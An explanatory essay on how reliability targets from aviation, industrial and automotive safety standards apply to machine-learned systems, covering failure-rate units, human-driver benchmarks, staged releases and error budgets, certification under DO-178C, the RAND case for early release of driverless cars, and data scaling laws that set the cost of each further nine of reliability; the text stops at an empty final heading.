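# Reliability requirements for learned systems in safety-critical use, and the cost of the last increments of reliability

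## Failure rates, nines and the targets that safety-critical industries set

A learned system has at least one function that comes from training a model on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Examples include software that picks out pedestrians in a driverless car's camera images and software that looks for tumours in scans. Engineers call a function safety-critical when its failure can cause death, serious injury or comparable harm.

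Aircraft designers have worked to numerical limits on failure since the 1960s, and other industries have since adopted their own. These limits are hard to apply to learned systems because developers usually report the percentage of test cases a model gets right, while aircraft regulators use failures per flight hour, and converting one measure to the other is harder than it looks. The conversion affects how reliable a learned system has to be, what each further cut in its error rate costs, and whether a company may release an unfinished system and repair it in use, as software companies routinely do.

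### Failures, nines and hazards

A failure rate is the number of times a system fails per demand, per hour or per mile. People in the field often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Each also prevents fewer failures than the one before. Going from two nines to three prevents nine failures in every thousand uses, and going from three to four prevents nine in every ten thousand.

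Software does not wear out as a bearing does, but it can still have a failure rate. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained why in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A program gives either a correct or an incorrect answer for each input, and its failures are random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. Most trained models behave the same way once training is over, though language models often add some randomness of their own. The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its inputs, and it can change when the inputs change, even if the code stays the same.

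Reliability concerns how often a system fails, and safety concerns how often its failures do harm. A failure can create a hazard, which is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a university text on protective systems, gives the example of a washing machine whose door opens while the drum is turning. The result may be water on the floor, or crushed fingers if somebody reaches in. If a pedestrian detector reports a person who is not there, the car brakes unnecessarily and is occasionally hit from behind, but if it misses a person who is there, the car may kill them. An adjustment that removes ten misses but adds a thousand false alarms therefore makes the detector less reliable by simple count, and quite possibly makes the car safer.

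### The numerical targets

In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts the possible failures of a large aircraft's systems by the harm they would do and allows each class a range of probability per flight hour. Process plants, railways and many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety functions, or standards related to it. Under IEC 61508, each safety function gets a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The level limits dangerous failures per demand for a function that has to act less than once a year, as an emergency shutdown might, and dangerous failures per hour for one that acts more often or continuously.

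| Grade | What it stands for | Failures allowed per hour | Failures allowed per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ | – |
| Aviation: major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | – |
| Aviation: hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ | – |
| Aviation: catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | – |
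| SIL 1 | Cuts a risk 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | Cuts a risk 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | Cuts a risk 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | Cuts a risk 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

The risk reduction in the SIL rows applies to the per-demand scale. A function with a limit of 5 × 10⁻³ per demand falls in SIL 2 and is allowed to fail once in 200 demands, so if it is needed once a year, the dangerous event happens about once in 200 years. Lundteigen treats anything below 10⁻⁵ per demand as unrealistic. Some industries exclude even SIL 4 for the same reason, though railway signalling relies on it.

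The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from a fairly rough calculation, which the FAA recounts in an appendix. In the 1960s the British regulator, preparing to certify Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Because checking that total for a whole aircraft proved impractical, the regulator assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allotted each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

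If 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 50,000 hours, the fleet flies 5 × 10⁷ hours in all. A single failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour then has about a 5% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, and a hundred such conditions would produce about five catastrophes. The FAA says that its values are not accident-rate goals, and it does not rely on calculated probability alone. Designers must assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely that is, and show that its failure would not be catastrophic. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is also not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

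The number also does not cover mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. The FAA calls such a mistake an "error", which may cause a failure but is not one. It relies on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors, and requires more rigour when the possible consequences are more severe. Engineers call the grades of required rigour assurance levels. In aviation they run from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those with no effect on safety. A trained model's wrong answer looks much more like a design mistake than like a broken part. It is therefore not obvious that anyone can hold a model to 10⁻⁹ as they would a set of redundant pumps, and aviation regulators have had to work out separate rules for machine learning.

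A safety integrity level (SIL) likewise sets both a target failure probability and how strict the requirements on architecture and programming methods are. Lundteigen explains that engineers cannot work out from a probability which architecture or programming methods to use, and that the probability leaves out some kinds of failure.

Under ISO 26262, the automotive standard, analysts assign each hazardous event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. They judge how bad the injuries could be (severity), how often a car is in a situation where the fault would matter (exposure), and how likely the driver or others are to avoid the harm (controllability). Sudden loss of braking on a fast road rates badly on all three, so it is assigned a D. The level determines how strictly the manufacturer has to specify, design, review and test. ISO 26262 includes numerical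 targets for random hardware failures, but an ASIL is mainly not a probability, and software can be rated D without anyone having measured how often it fails. Controllability also assumes a driver, which a driverless car doesn't have.

### The same target in different units

Butler and Finelli converted an aviation-style target into the unit that a programmer sees. They took a requirement of at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure over a 10-hour mission, and software that reads its inputs 10 times a second. If each input carries the same small probability of failure *p*, and *K* inputs arrive per hour for *t* hours, the probability *P* of at least one failure is

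P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

and therefore

p = −ln(1 − P) / (Kt).

Ten inputs a second for ten hours is 360,000 inputs. When *P* is this small, −ln(1 − *P*) is approximately *P*, so *p* is 10⁻⁹ divided by 360,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, which is a reliability of more than fourteen nines.

An image classifier in the same loop that labels 99.9% of images correctly would get 36 of the 36,000 images it sees each hour wrong, or 360 over the mission. If the errors fall at random, it has about a 55% chance of going a minute without one. Counting each wrong label as a failure, its failure rate is about 360 billion times the target. This comparison is unfair in one respect, because a wrong label on one image is not yet a failure of the vehicle. Still, we can infer very little about safety per hour from three nines on a test set.

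Failure rates in different units are easy to confuse. A target of 10⁻⁹ per 10-hour mission is ten times stricter than the FAA's 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA's target equals 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per input at the same speed, but 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ for a system that processes one input a minute. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, list SIL 4 as a dangerous failure probability below 10⁻⁵ without giving a unit. That figure is the lower limit of the SIL 4 band per demand, but it is far above the band per hour. Testing a system for long enough to demonstrate such low rates is harder than converting between units.

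### Human drivers as a yardstick

The limits in the table are absolute. A regulator fixes a number that applies regardless of what did the job before. For driverless cars, people more often propose a comparative target, such as "better than a competent human driver". The two approaches partly overlap, because the Concorde figure started from the accident rate at the time, but a comparative target requires someone to measure human performance.

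NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, estimated in *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* that 36,640 people died in traffic in 2025, the latest full year available. That is 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one in about 91 million miles. The regulator's estimate for the first half of 2026 is lower, at 1.02, as Potter reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, but half-year figures can mislead because the rate tends to climb during the year. In 2014, it rose from 0.99 in the first quarter to 1.17 in the last, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, estimated a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, about a tenth above NHTSA's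 figure for the same period.

Comparing a driver with a model requires converting miles to decisions, which is guesswork. Suppose a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and there is one death per 100 million miles. Then one decision in 10 billion is fatal, a rate of 10⁻¹⁰, or ten nines of reliability. Nobody has a good way to count decisions, and assuming 10 per mile would remove a nine, while assuming 1,000 would add one. The calculation also treats every death as the result of exactly one decision. Most importantly, it counts only fatal decisions, while drivers constantly misjudge things without consequence because other people brake or the road happens to be empty. Comparing a driver's ten nines of avoiding deaths with a model's three nines of labeling images correctly therefore exaggerates the human lead, perhaps by a lot, though it does give a fair idea of how rare the worst outcomes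 are.

The human driving record looks closer to aviation's targets when measured per hour. At an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour, the 2025 rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of driving. That is around 300 times the FAA's limit for one catastrophic failure condition, but only about three times the 10⁻⁷ that the British regulator allowed for all of an aircraft's systems together. Even the second comparison mixes road deaths from every cause with air accidents from a single cause.

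Defining a "competent" driver also means choosing which drivers to compare against. The national average of 1.10 includes drunk drivers, speeding drivers, old cars and dark rural roads. A sober, attentive driver in a modern car does better than that, so a system that matched the average would be worse than the person it replaces on many trips. The benchmark also changes over time, as US road deaths fell by 6.7% between 2024 and 2025. Because deaths are so rare, companies comparing driverless fleets with human drivers mostly count less severe crashes.

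### Why test accuracy is not a failure rate in use

An accuracy of 99.9% is an average over a test set, and it gives every error the same weight. Rabanser and colleagues, who study AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by taking actions, often on a computer), point out that such a score counts a harmless formatting slip the same as the deletion of a user's files. They leave safety out of their own overall reliability score for much the same reason, since an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still average well.

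Averages also hide whether failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each succeed in half of their attempts. The first always succeeds at the same half of its tasks, so its users can learn to give the other half to somebody else. The second has even odds on every task. To distinguish such agents, Rabanser and colleagues run each task repeatedly, find the success rate *p* on that task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.

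The timing of errors also matters. The conversion from missions to inputs assumed that each input fails independently, but consecutive camera images are taken a tenth of a second apart and are almost identical. At 99.9% accuracy, the classifier's 36 errors an hour might be isolated, in which case software that tracks objects from one image to the next could smooth them away. They might also fall in a single run of 3.6 seconds, during which a car travelling at 30 miles an hour would cover nearly 50 metres without registering one particular pedestrian.

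Finally, the data a model receives in use may differ from the data it was trained or tested on, which is called distribution shift. The effect can be large even when every condition appeared in the earlier data and only the proportions change. Suppose a detector errs on 0.05% of daylight images and 2% of images taken in heavy rain at night. If 2% of the test set is night rain and the rest is daylight, the overall error rate is 0.09%, and the developer can report 99.9% accuracy. During a wet winter in which 30% of driving happens in night rain, the error rate is 0.64%, about seven times as high. Conditions missing from the test set are a worse problem, because the developer has no measured error rate to reweight.

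The usual defence is to state an operational design domain, which lists the places, weather, speeds and users for which the makers intend the system to work. Aviation has long done something similar with equipment. The FAA expects a manufacturer to qualify a device for an environment at least as severe as the one it will operate in. However, heat and vibration are much easier to specify than everything a camera may see on a street.

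Aviation practice also differs from test-set accuracy in how it treats difficult conditions inside the domain. The FAA says that analysts calculating risk should usually assign a probability of 1 to a condition that an aircraft is meant to fly in, such as cloud, although it publishes lower figures that they may use for some other conditions. As a rule, then, they do not average failures in cloud over the hours of clear sky. By that convention, if a carmaker allows its car to be driven in rain at night, the car's detector would have an error rate of 2%.

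## Shipping unfinished software, and whether learned systems can be released that way

Most software companies would release a product that gets 2% of its inputs wrong in some conditions, then monitor it and fix it in later versions. Makers of aircraft software have to finish it, and show that they have, before release. Both practices developed around code that people write line by line, and learned systems cause problems for both.

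### How software companies release unfinished work

A minimum viable product is the smallest version of a product that some customers will use. Its developers leave out most of the planned features, release what they have and decide what to build next from how customers react. They also rank known bugs by severity, usually release once they have dealt with the worst, and often list the rest in the release notes under "known issues".

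Many teams limit the damage from unknown bugs with a staged rollout, releasing a new version to a small share of users first and then to everyone else in steps. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls the first group the canary. Engineers compare its error rate with that of users still on the old version. If a faulty release fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 1%.

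When the canary does badly, the team rolls back to the old version. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, explains that Google's engineers assume any new release may contain bugs, so they roll back first and look for the cause afterwards. They avoid patching the new version on the spot because code written in a hurry often fails to fix the problem or makes it worse. Rollback also takes preparation, because if a release changes the layout of a database, the old version may not work with the new layout. Hilton's solution is to release an intermediate version that adds no features but can handle the new layout, and only then change the database.

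### Error budgets

An error budget is the amount of failure a team allows itself in a given period before it stops releasing changes. Google's *Introduction*, from its book on running large online services, defines it as one minus the availability target. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, the figure in Google's *Availability Table*. A 20-minute outage leaves 23.2 minutes for the rest of the month.

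Large services rarely fail for everyone at once, so Google usually counts failed requests. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out the rules for an imaginary phone game. If the game's servers receive a million requests in four weeks, a 99.9% target gives the team an error budget of 1,000 failures. Assuming the requests arrive evenly, a release that fails 20% of them would use up the budget in about three hours and 20 minutes. If the release handled only 5% of the traffic, this would take nearly three days. If the team exceeds its budget for the preceding four weeks, it halts all changes except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. If one incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team also has to investigate it and write up the causes.

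Halting releases helps because, by Google's count, changes to a running system cause roughly 70% of outages. The budget also settles a recurring dispute between developers, whose managers judge them on new features, and the engineers who keep the service running. Developers may take risks while some budget remains. Google's *Embracing Risk* treats greatly exceeding the reliability target as a waste, since the team could have worked on features instead.

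### When releasing early makes sense

Google considers 100% the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. A user's phone and home network fail far more often than a good online service, so users don't notice the difference between 99.999% and 100%.

More generally, releasing early makes sense if failures cause little damage and are easy to notice and reverse, and if the team can repair them quickly. The unfinished product also has to be worth having. Unlike a parachute that opens only halfway, a map without cycle routes is still useful to drivers.

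Google illustrates how little a failure can cost with a service that earns $1 million. Raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% would bring in another $900, so the improvement is worthwhile only if it costs less than that. Suppose the $1 million comes from a million requests. The improvement then prevents 900 failures, each worth a dollar. If one in a hundred of those failures killed somebody, the improvement would prevent nine deaths, and $900 would be an absurd limit on what to spend on it.

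Teams learn from their mistakes faster when failures are visible. In *Five Nine Problems*, an essay on a personal engineering blog, a programmer recalls writing code that failed only when a 16-bit checksum of the input was zero, which happens once in 65,536 inputs. Code review and some random testing missed the bug. The code failed within an hour of going into use, and he could find the bug because the failure was noticeable.

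Whether a fault can be undone matters even for ordinary web services. Google describes a contacts application in which one fault stops profile pictures from loading and another shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both might produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down in response to the leak, because a later release can't undo the disclosure.

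### Avionics software under DO-178C

DO-178C is the main standard manufacturers use to show regulators that aircraft software is fit for use. Engineers start with a hazard analysis and set each function's assurance level by the harm its failure could do. For example, the software that raises the spoilers, panels on the wing that reduce lift after landing, gets a strict level because the aircraft could crash if all the spoilers came up during the approach.

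Engineers next write the requirements. One might be that the spoilers deploy only if the wheels carry the aircraft's weight and either the throttles are at idle or the pilot has selected reverse thrust. Engineers refine each requirement until a programmer can write code from it. They must be able to trace all code to a requirement and every requirement to its tests. The tests must also cover abnormal conditions. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists equipment failures, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data among the conditions that engineers evaluate.

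Structural coverage measures how much of the code those tests have exercised. The spoiler rule has the form "A and (B or C)", and how thoroughly engineers must test it depends on the level:

- At level C, the tests must run every statement. One test in which the spoilers deploy may be enough.
- At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false, so the rule needs at least two tests.
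- At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. With weight on the wheels, idle throttles and no reverse thrust, the spoilers deploy. They stay down if the weight is missing, and also if the throttles are not at idle. Selecting reverse thrust with the throttles off idle makes them deploy again. That is four tests out of eight possible combinations.

If the tests never run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for. At the stricter levels, someone other than the author has to do much of the checking. Any later change goes through a controlled process in which engineers work out which requirements and tests it affects and repeat the relevant work.

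An aviation regulator does not approve a function that is 95% complete on the promise that the rest will follow. The manufacturer can either finish it or apply with a smaller function that is complete, which is as close as avionics comes to a minimum viable product. The regulator can approve software with known bugs, but the manufacturer has to declare them and show that they leave the aircraft safe, whereas a software company can just list them in its release notes.

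### Where learned systems fit neither approach

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics supplier, argue in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that several steps of this process fail for a trained model. The first problem is with requirements. An engineer can write that a camera system shall detect every pedestrian within 50 metres, but cannot refine that requirement into rules a programmer could implement. Machine learning is used for the job because nobody can write those rules. The training images supply the rest of the specification. If they include nobody in a wheelchair, the model may not recognise wheelchair users as pedestrians, and a reviewer who reads only the written requirements won't find the gap.

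Tracing requirements to the implementation doesn't work either. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there may be millions of them. No engineer can identify the weights that deal with wheelchairs, or say which requirement a single weight serves.

Structural coverage stops being a useful measure for neural networks because a typical network performs the same multiplications and additions on every input. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test case can therefore reach 100% coverage. An image of an empty road would do so without showing whether the network can detect a pedestrian. In the spoiler code, a branch that no test has taken shows that some behavior is untested, but a network's equivalent of that branch is somewhere in its weights, and running all the arithmetic doesn't reveal it.

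Developers train a network on powerful computers and then move it to a small computer on the aircraft. Differences between the two can also subtly change the network's outputs. Two earlier industry reports that Bezzecchi and colleagues cite concluded that traditional assurance methods alone are not enough.

The software company's methods have different problems, and the first is monitoring. A detector that misses a pedestrian returns its answer in the usual time and format, so a monitoring system that counts error codes and slow responses records a success. Somebody has to find out what was in front of the camera before the system can count the miss. If a model overlooks a tumour in a scan, finding out may take years. Until then the mistake doesn't count against the error budget, and the team keeps releasing new versions.

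Repairs to a learned model are also harder to contain. Google recommends small, self-contained changes because they take less work and are easier to undo. Retraining can change most of a model's weights at once, and the model uses largely the same weights for every image, so training it on new pictures of wheelchairs may change how it handles bicycles. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 100,000 test images wrong, and retraining corrects 500 of those errors but introduces 300 new ones. The error rate falls from 1% to 0.8%, but the model now gets 300 images wrong that it used to get right. Under DO-178C's logic, an engineer would have to repeat every test after each retraining. Medical regulators have devised ways to approve some updates in advance. Rollback still works well, because the team can restore the old weights exactly from a file.

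Every copy of a model also has the same weaknesses. If one human driver misreads an odd junction, the next may well read it correctly, but a thousand cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake. A correction can reach all of them as quickly as the fault did. A staged rollout limits how many cars receive a new fault if the fault occurs often enough for the first group to reveal it.

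Fatal faults are usually too rare to show up in a trial on part of a fleet. If a company has 1,000 driverless cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year, and it installs new software on 50 of them, those 50 will drive 2.5 million miles in a year. Even if the new version caused deaths at twice the national rate for 2025, the expected number would be about 0.055, and the trial would most likely end without a death. The company can track near misses and minor crashes instead, but it then has to assume that they rise and fall with deaths.

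### The case for early release

One argument for releasing a learned system before it is nearly perfect is that wider use turns up rare cases. If a situation occurs once in 10 million miles, 100 test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would meet it about once every two years. At the same mileage, 100,000 customers' cars would meet it about 500 times a year. This helps only if the company notices these cases. Hard braking is obvious in a car's records, but the records may show no sign that a car passed close to a pedestrian it never detected.

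The other argument is that people die while a safer technology waits for approval. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research organisation, put numbers on this in their report *The Enemy of Good*, which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises. Their model takes into account how fast people replace their cars, how fast driverless cars improve, how much more or less people drive and whether ordinary cars become safer too. Two of its scenarios compare early release with delay:

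| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the delayed ones even go on sale. By then they have also begun to replace ordinary cars, which takes decades in either scenario. That head start accounts for much of the difference of 520,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran, and in the near term in most. Kalra and Groves (2017) argue in the model's documentation, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, that the cars' effects may be much greater in the long term than in the short term, so a policy based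 only on safety on the day of release leaves out most of what matters. RAND discloses that Kalra's husband co-founded the driverless-vehicle company Nuro and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report, which was peer-reviewed.

These are projections, and their dates have already slipped, as no carmaker put a driverless car on sale to the public in 2020. The result also depends on the cars improving with mileage and on the public accepting them in the meantime, which could be difficult. If cars that were 10% safer than average drove 5% of American miles, they would prevent about 180 of the 36,640 deaths in a year like 2025. About 1,650 people would still die in driverless-car crashes. Their families would know what had killed them, but nobody could identify the 180 people who survived. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a crash could stop the industry and cost more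 lives than waiting, and she thought the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Issues in Science and Technology's *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?* argues that to win public trust, these vehicles must at least match the safety people already expect from conventional ones.

A more serious difficulty is knowing whether the cars are 10% safer, and RAND acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell. If a company believed its cars were 10% safer but they were 10% more dangerous, the same 5% of miles would cause about 180 extra deaths a year. Telling those two cases apart takes far more driving than recognising a car that is ten times safer than a human driver. A low safety threshold for release therefore requires better measurement than a high one.

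Kalra and Groves's argument is also narrower than the usual case for shipping unfinished software, because it assumes that even the early cars are safer than the drivers they replace. Their scenarios show that waiting for nearly perfect cars may lead to more deaths, but they don't support releasing a car that is worse than a human driver in the hope that updates will improve it.

### The case against

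People who install a test version of an application choose to do so and can delete it, but pedestrians can't opt out of sharing the street with a driverless car running unfinished software, and they get little direct benefit from it. They never agreed to share the road with newly licensed teenagers either, and Kalra makes a similar comparison when she asks whether driverless cars should start out at a teenager's level or a professional's. But a teenager's bad habits affect only one car, and a court can take away the licence, whereas a fault in a model may be in every car of the fleet.

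Total deaths can also fall while deaths rise in some groups. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some period, and a driverless fleet covering the same miles would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but deaths among pedestrians, who did not choose the technology, would rise by 50%. A company that wants to release early should therefore have to show how the risk changes for each group as well as in total.

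The most obvious objection to early release is that some harm is irreversible. A rollback protects the next pedestrian but cannot help one the car has already hit. Deaths caused by delay are also irreversible, including those of people killed by drunk drivers while regulators wait for a better machine. If a system is demonstrably safer than what it replaces, including for bystanders, irreversibility is a reason to release it. If nobody knows whether it is safer, early release is an experiment on people who did not volunteer, and the error budget is a poor guide because some of the failures it allows are deaths.

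Developers can sometimes change these conditions by limiting what a model does without a person. They can run a new driving model in cars that people are driving, without letting it steer, and record where its choices differ from the driver's. They can have a model read scans that a radiologist also reads. They can let a language-model agent draft an email but have a person send it. In each case a mistake does less harm and somebody has a chance to catch it first, so an unfinished model may be acceptable even if it would not be acceptable working on its own.

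A check on a learned system's output protects people only from the errors it catches. *Five Nine Problems* makes this point about systems that handle the easy half of a job and hand over the rest. Such systems can be very useful, but they must recognise nearly every case they might get wrong. If a model errs on 2% of scans and the radiologist catches 99% of those errors, 200 wrong results per million scans still reach patients.

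## What it costs to lower the error rate of a learned system

A radiologist who catches 99% of a model's errors still misses the other 1%, so the developer will also want to lower the model's own error rate. People who have spent years building such systems disagree about what that costs.

### Three claims about the price of a nine

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that self-driving is a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

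Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the driverless-taxi company Waymo, said in a 2026 talk at Y Combinator's Startup School that each additional nine of reliability takes roughly ten times as much effort as the one before, according to Pplware's *Waymo revela o erro que está a impedir a Tesla de chegar*. Google's *Embracing Risk* gives a higher figure for online services, where one improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the last. In The Technium's *The March of Nines*, the writer Kevin Kelly attributes the rule that each nine takes equal work to "workplace folklore" and the tenfold rule to "some technologists", and he offers no data for either.

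Each claim implies a formula. Let *c* be the effort needed for the first nine, *W* the total effort so far and ε the error rate. If every nine takes effort *c*, then *W* produces *W*/*c* nines. If each takes ten times the effort of the last, *k* nines take *c* + 10*c* + 100*c* + … = *c*(10^k − 1)/9. For comparison, the table applies the hundredfold increase at every step, although Google didn't claim that it happens at every step.

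| Rule | Error rate after total effort *W* | Cost of the fifth nine if the first four cost $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Every nine costs the same | ε = 10^(−W/c) | $250 million |
| Each costs 10 times the last | ε ≈ c/(9W) | $9 billion |
| Each costs 100 times the last | ε ≈ √(c/(99W)) | $99 billion |

Dolgov may also have said that a working demo is at most 1% of the work. The only source is Summify's *Waymo Co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov*, a machine-written summary of the talk, which also describes Waymo's early demonstrations as the first 90% of the work. That phrase may be a garbled reference to 90% reliability. The 1% figure roughly matches the tenfold rule. If the first nine takes 1 unit of effort, the next two take 10 and 100, so a demo with one nine takes 0.9% of the effort of a product with three. Under Karpathy's rule, a demo would be 1% of the work only if the product had 100 nines.

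Measured in time, the ratio is different. According to *lessons from dmitri dolgov*, Buteau's compilation of Dolgov's public remarks, Google's early self-driving team set two goals, 100,000 autonomous miles and ten 100-mile routes without intervention, and met both in about 18 months. The product took roughly another 15 years, so the demo took about a tenth of the time. The demo could still have been 1% of the work if Waymo put in ten times as much effort per year afterwards. For the same reason, Karpathy's two or three nines in five years don't show that each took equal work. A company that keeps adding engineers, computers and test cars can gain nines at a steady pace while the cost of each one rises steeply.

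### How much data another nine takes

Karpathy and Dolgov were speaking from experience, but researchers have measured one part of the cost, which is training data. They train the same kind of model on larger and larger sets of examples and record the error each time. Over a wide range, the results usually fit a power law,

ε = a n^(−b)

where *n* is the number of examples, *a* sets the overall level of error and the exponent *b* sets how fast it falls. For two datasets of sizes n₁ and n₂, dividing one error rate by the other gives

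ε₁/ε₂ = (n₂/n₁)^b.

One more nine means that the left side equals 10, so n₂/n₁ = 10^(1/b).

| Exponent *b* | Data needed to halve the error | To gain one nine | To gain two nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.35 | 7.2 times | 720 times | 520,000 times |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times | 10²⁰ times |

The tenfold rule is also a power law, with *b* = 1, and the hundredfold rule has *b* = 0.5. In statistics, averaging away random noise gives an exponent of 0.5, and an exponent of 1 is typical when the examples contain no noise and the model can represent the correct rule exactly. Karpathy's rule is an exponential, which eventually falls faster than any power law.

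Measured exponents tend to be lower than either. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu tested models for image classification, speech recognition, translation and language modelling, and found exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35. The exponent for image classification was about 0.31, which means that each additional nine takes about 1,700 times as much data. A developer with a million labelled images would need 1.7 billion for the next nine and about 3 trillion for the one after. Hestness and colleagues fitted their curves over a much narrower range than that, so these figures illustrate how steep the curve is and are not forecasts.

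In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss falls as a power of the amount of training data, with an exponent of about 0.095, so doubling the data cuts the loss by about 6%. The loss measures how low a probability the model assigned to the word that actually came next. A tenfold cut in loss is not equivalent to a tenfold cut in the error rate on a task, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large improvement on some tasks.

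In driving, too, a lower average loss does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Mustafa Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained models on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how road users would move and to plan the car's own path. The loss fell as a power law in the amount of computing, and performance in simulated driving improved too. They found that the model should grow about 1.5 times as fast as the dataset, so a team with ten times the computing power would use a model about four times as large and about two and a half times the data. But most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model can lower its average loss considerably by predicting ordinary traffic better, while its crash rate depends on moments that hardly affect the average.

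### Where the curve flattens

A pure power law would reach any error rate eventually. Real curves level off, so researchers often add a constant, ε∞, for the error that remains however much data they use:

ε = ε∞ + a n^(−b).

Suppose this floor is 0.1%, the exponent is 0.5, and the model currently errs on 1% of inputs. More data can shrink only the 0.9 percentage points above the floor. Reaching an error rate of 0.2% takes 81 times as much data, and reaching 0.11% takes 8,100 times as much. No amount of data is enough to reach 0.1%.

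Some floors on the error rate come from mistakes in the labels. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. In the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, about 6% were wrong, so a model that was right about every photograph would appear to get about 6% of them wrong. A developer can lower this floor by having several people check each label, but this becomes more expensive with each additional nine of reliability, because measuring an error rate of 0.1% requires labels that are wrong much less often than that. Mistakes in the training labels matter less if they are random, since they partly cancel out. But if annotators consistently label mobility scooters as motorcycles, the model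 will learn to do the same.

Ambiguous inputs set a minimum error rate that relabelling can't lower. If dust hides a pedestrian from the camera, the image doesn't contain the information the model needs, and a million similar images won't supply it. Dolgov argues on these grounds that "weak sensing" makes a car's safety curve flatten "way too early", as TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reports. Adding a second sensor such as lidar, which measures distances with lasers, lowers the minimum error rate. Dolgov described a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera showed almost nothing but lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside.

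Dolgov warned developers against choosing the technology that improves fastest at first and assuming it will keep improving. Laura Major, head of the rival company Motional, told TechRadar that some startups reached 90% performance very quickly, often with cameras alone. Waymo and Motional both sell the multi-sensor approach, so neither is a neutral judge of Tesla, which relies on cameras. Karpathy told Patel that he considers Tesla's approach more scalable. Dolgov accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for roughly matching a human driver, so part of the disagreement is about how reliable the product needs to be.

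### Finding the next fault

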